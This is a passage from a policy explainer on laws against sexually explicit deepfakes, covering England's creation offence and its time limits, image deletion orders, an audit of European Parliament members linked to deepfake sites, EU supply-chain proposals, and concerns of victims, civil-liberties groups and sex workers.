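A charge under section 66E must be brought within three years of the offence and within six months of having enough evidence. Even this longer time limit can let an offender escape. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* extends the same limit to those offences of sharing, taking or copying an intimate image that only magistrates can try.

Suppose a man makes a fake nude of a colleague on 1 March 2026. If prosecutors have enough evidence by 1 June 2027, they must charge him by about 1 December that year. If police first find the image in January 2029, the three-year limit expires first, so prosecutors have until the start of March to charge him. If police find it that April, it is too late to charge him with making it. Because possession is not an offence, he can then keep the picture legally, though sharing it would be a new offence.

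Section 102 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates a new image deletion order, which lets a court require a convicted offender to destroy, delete or take down an image, as far as is reasonably practicable. The order can also cover other intimate images of the same person, including real ones. Digital files count as deleted only if nobody can recover them. A court that could make an order but decides not to must give reasons.

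Courts could already confiscate the image and the device, and Kangs Solicitors note that the device may then be destroyed. A deletion order can also cover a copy held elsewhere, such as in a cloud account. An offender who secretly keeps a copy in breach of the order faces up to five years in prison, ten times the maximum for making the image. But the order can be enforced only if somebody finds out about the copy.

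The section may also leave the means of making new images untouched. It covers photographs, films and stored data that software can convert into them. An adapter trained on a woman's face is probably none of these, since it can help produce new pictures of her but doesn't contain any particular one. A court could take the computer that holds the adapter, but it would have to read the law broadly to order the offender to delete a copy stored elsewhere.

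In August 2026, the government's legislation website still listed section 102 as not in force. Courts can't make these orders for offences committed before it comes into force, so people won't face them for images they have already made since February.

### Declaring it wrong

One survivor quoted by #NotYourPorn said the police had made her feel as if the abuse "wasn't even a crime". Before February 2026, an officer could often have correctly told a woman that making a fake nude of her was legal. Now that making one is an offence, that answer would be wrong, and a school or an employer has firmer grounds for treating the act as serious misconduct.

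A ban on creation can also influence what companies do, even if police never identify anyone who makes the images at home. The government has made creation a priority offence under the Online Safety Act, according to Refuge, a British domestic abuse charity. Platforms must take proactive steps against priority offences.

Bailie (2026), in *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly, found that a small but growing number of jurisdictions punish the creation of synthetic intimate images. The maximum prison sentence is two years in South Australia and five in Florida, where the offence also covers asking for an image. The Netherlands allows up to a year for producing or possessing a sexual image without the subject's consent, which avoids the gap in English law over old images. Northern Ireland's justice minister plans to add a creation offence too.

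A ban on creation shows what legislators think is wrong, but the public may not come to agree. A teenager may learn more from how a school handles the first complaint than from the statute. Public disapproval could grow without many convictions, but it probably would not survive a series of well-publicised cases in which police did nothing.

### The audit of women in the European Parliament

Shultz and colleagues call legal bans on deepfakes "important but ineffective". They argue that offenders are hard to identify, that victims have to find and report the images themselves, and that the tools stay available whatever happens to the images. For their October audit, they searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for deepfake pornography and similar material. They linked 50 members to such material, 46 of them women.

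For 46 of the 50 members, at least one search result led to no findable content or to a site the authorities had removed. Some of these pages may never have held an image, because websites misuse politicians' names to attract visitors. The audit is therefore better evidence of how badly search engines clean up their results than of how many members appear in such images. It can't detect private images, and it took place in late September, before the EU ban on nudification systems applied.

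Most of the proposals concern the supply chain. Search engines would automatically drop every result from a site that authorities have seized. App stores, payment providers, hosts and domain registrars would have to check whom they serve. They could also be liable for failing to prevent abuse, an idea borrowed from a British law under which a company can be convicted for not preventing bribery by people who act for it. Regulators would act without waiting for complaints and judge success by how much abuse they prevent rather than how many pictures they remove.

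The proposal to extend the EU ban to the misuse of open-weight models could be aimed at individuals or at developers and hosts. Covering individuals who misuse models at home would change the character of the AI Act, which largely exempts personal use, and regulators would have the same trouble detecting misuse as the police. Making developers and hosts answer for foreseeable misuse could affect future releases, but the dispute would again be about how long a safeguard has to last.

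Shultz and colleagues point out that a sexual deepfake of an identifiable politician already breaks the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. That argument is strong against a website but much weaker against someone who keeps an image on a laptop, because the GDPR doesn't apply to purely personal or household activity.

### Victims, civil liberties and lawful work

Refuge welcomed the English offence but calls conviction rates for intimate image abuse "woefully low". It wants mandatory training for police and prosecutors, and enforceable duties on platforms to find and remove abusive material so that survivors don't have to. Its specialist team, which handles all kinds of technology-related abuse, had 62% more referrals in 2025. The case for duties on companies is especially strong where images are private, because a woman can't report a picture she doesn't know about. Such duties can stop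 some people from getting a tool, but they come too late for people who already have one.

Civil-liberties critics fear that governments will try to close this gap by searching devices. A phone holds medical records, private messages and other people's secrets, and its owner may be innocent. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* already lets border officers search arriving travellers' devices for child sexual abuse material, and lets investigators extract information from online accounts, including in sexual abuse cases. The border power doesn't cover fake nudes of adults, but a government frustrated by a lack of convictions could ask Parliament to widen it. Routine searches would be disproportionate for an offence with a six-month maximum sentence. It is more reasonable to accept that some offenders will escape, as societies do with most crimes that people commit at home.

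EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal* raises a different concern about government power, warning that a "headline ban" shouldn't distract from other parts of the EU package, which delayed safeguards and weakened transparency. EDRi and its allies also complained that the AI Act still permits emotion recognition systems for use on migrants. These are good reasons to have opposed the package, but they don't count against the ban itself.

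Developers of open models have an interest in the creation offence succeeding, because it puts responsibility on the person who makes the image. AlgorithmWatch's *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence* repeats the demand that safeguards shouldn't hinder open-source development, which is easier to defend if police can deal with abusers. The more convincing the argument that the offence can't be enforced once models run at home, the stronger the case for preventing the next capable model from becoming public. People who use the argument to oppose all regulation overlook this.

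Artists who draw nudes and sex workers who sell lawful images also have reason to prefer an offence based on consent, because it does not cover pictures of willing adults or invented people. A company's filter usually blocks those pictures along with the abusive ones. An illustrator can avoid the filter by running a model on a home computer, but the privacy of home use also protects abusers from detection.

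Both filtering and abuse can harm sex workers. AlgorithmWatch's *Click, Strip, Repeat* reports that deepfake makers target them too, and that others typically don't regard them as victims. Selling real pictures of oneself is not consent to fake ones, but someone who makes a fake of a sex worker in England may argue that her work amounted to general consent, or that it supported a reasonable belief that she had consented.
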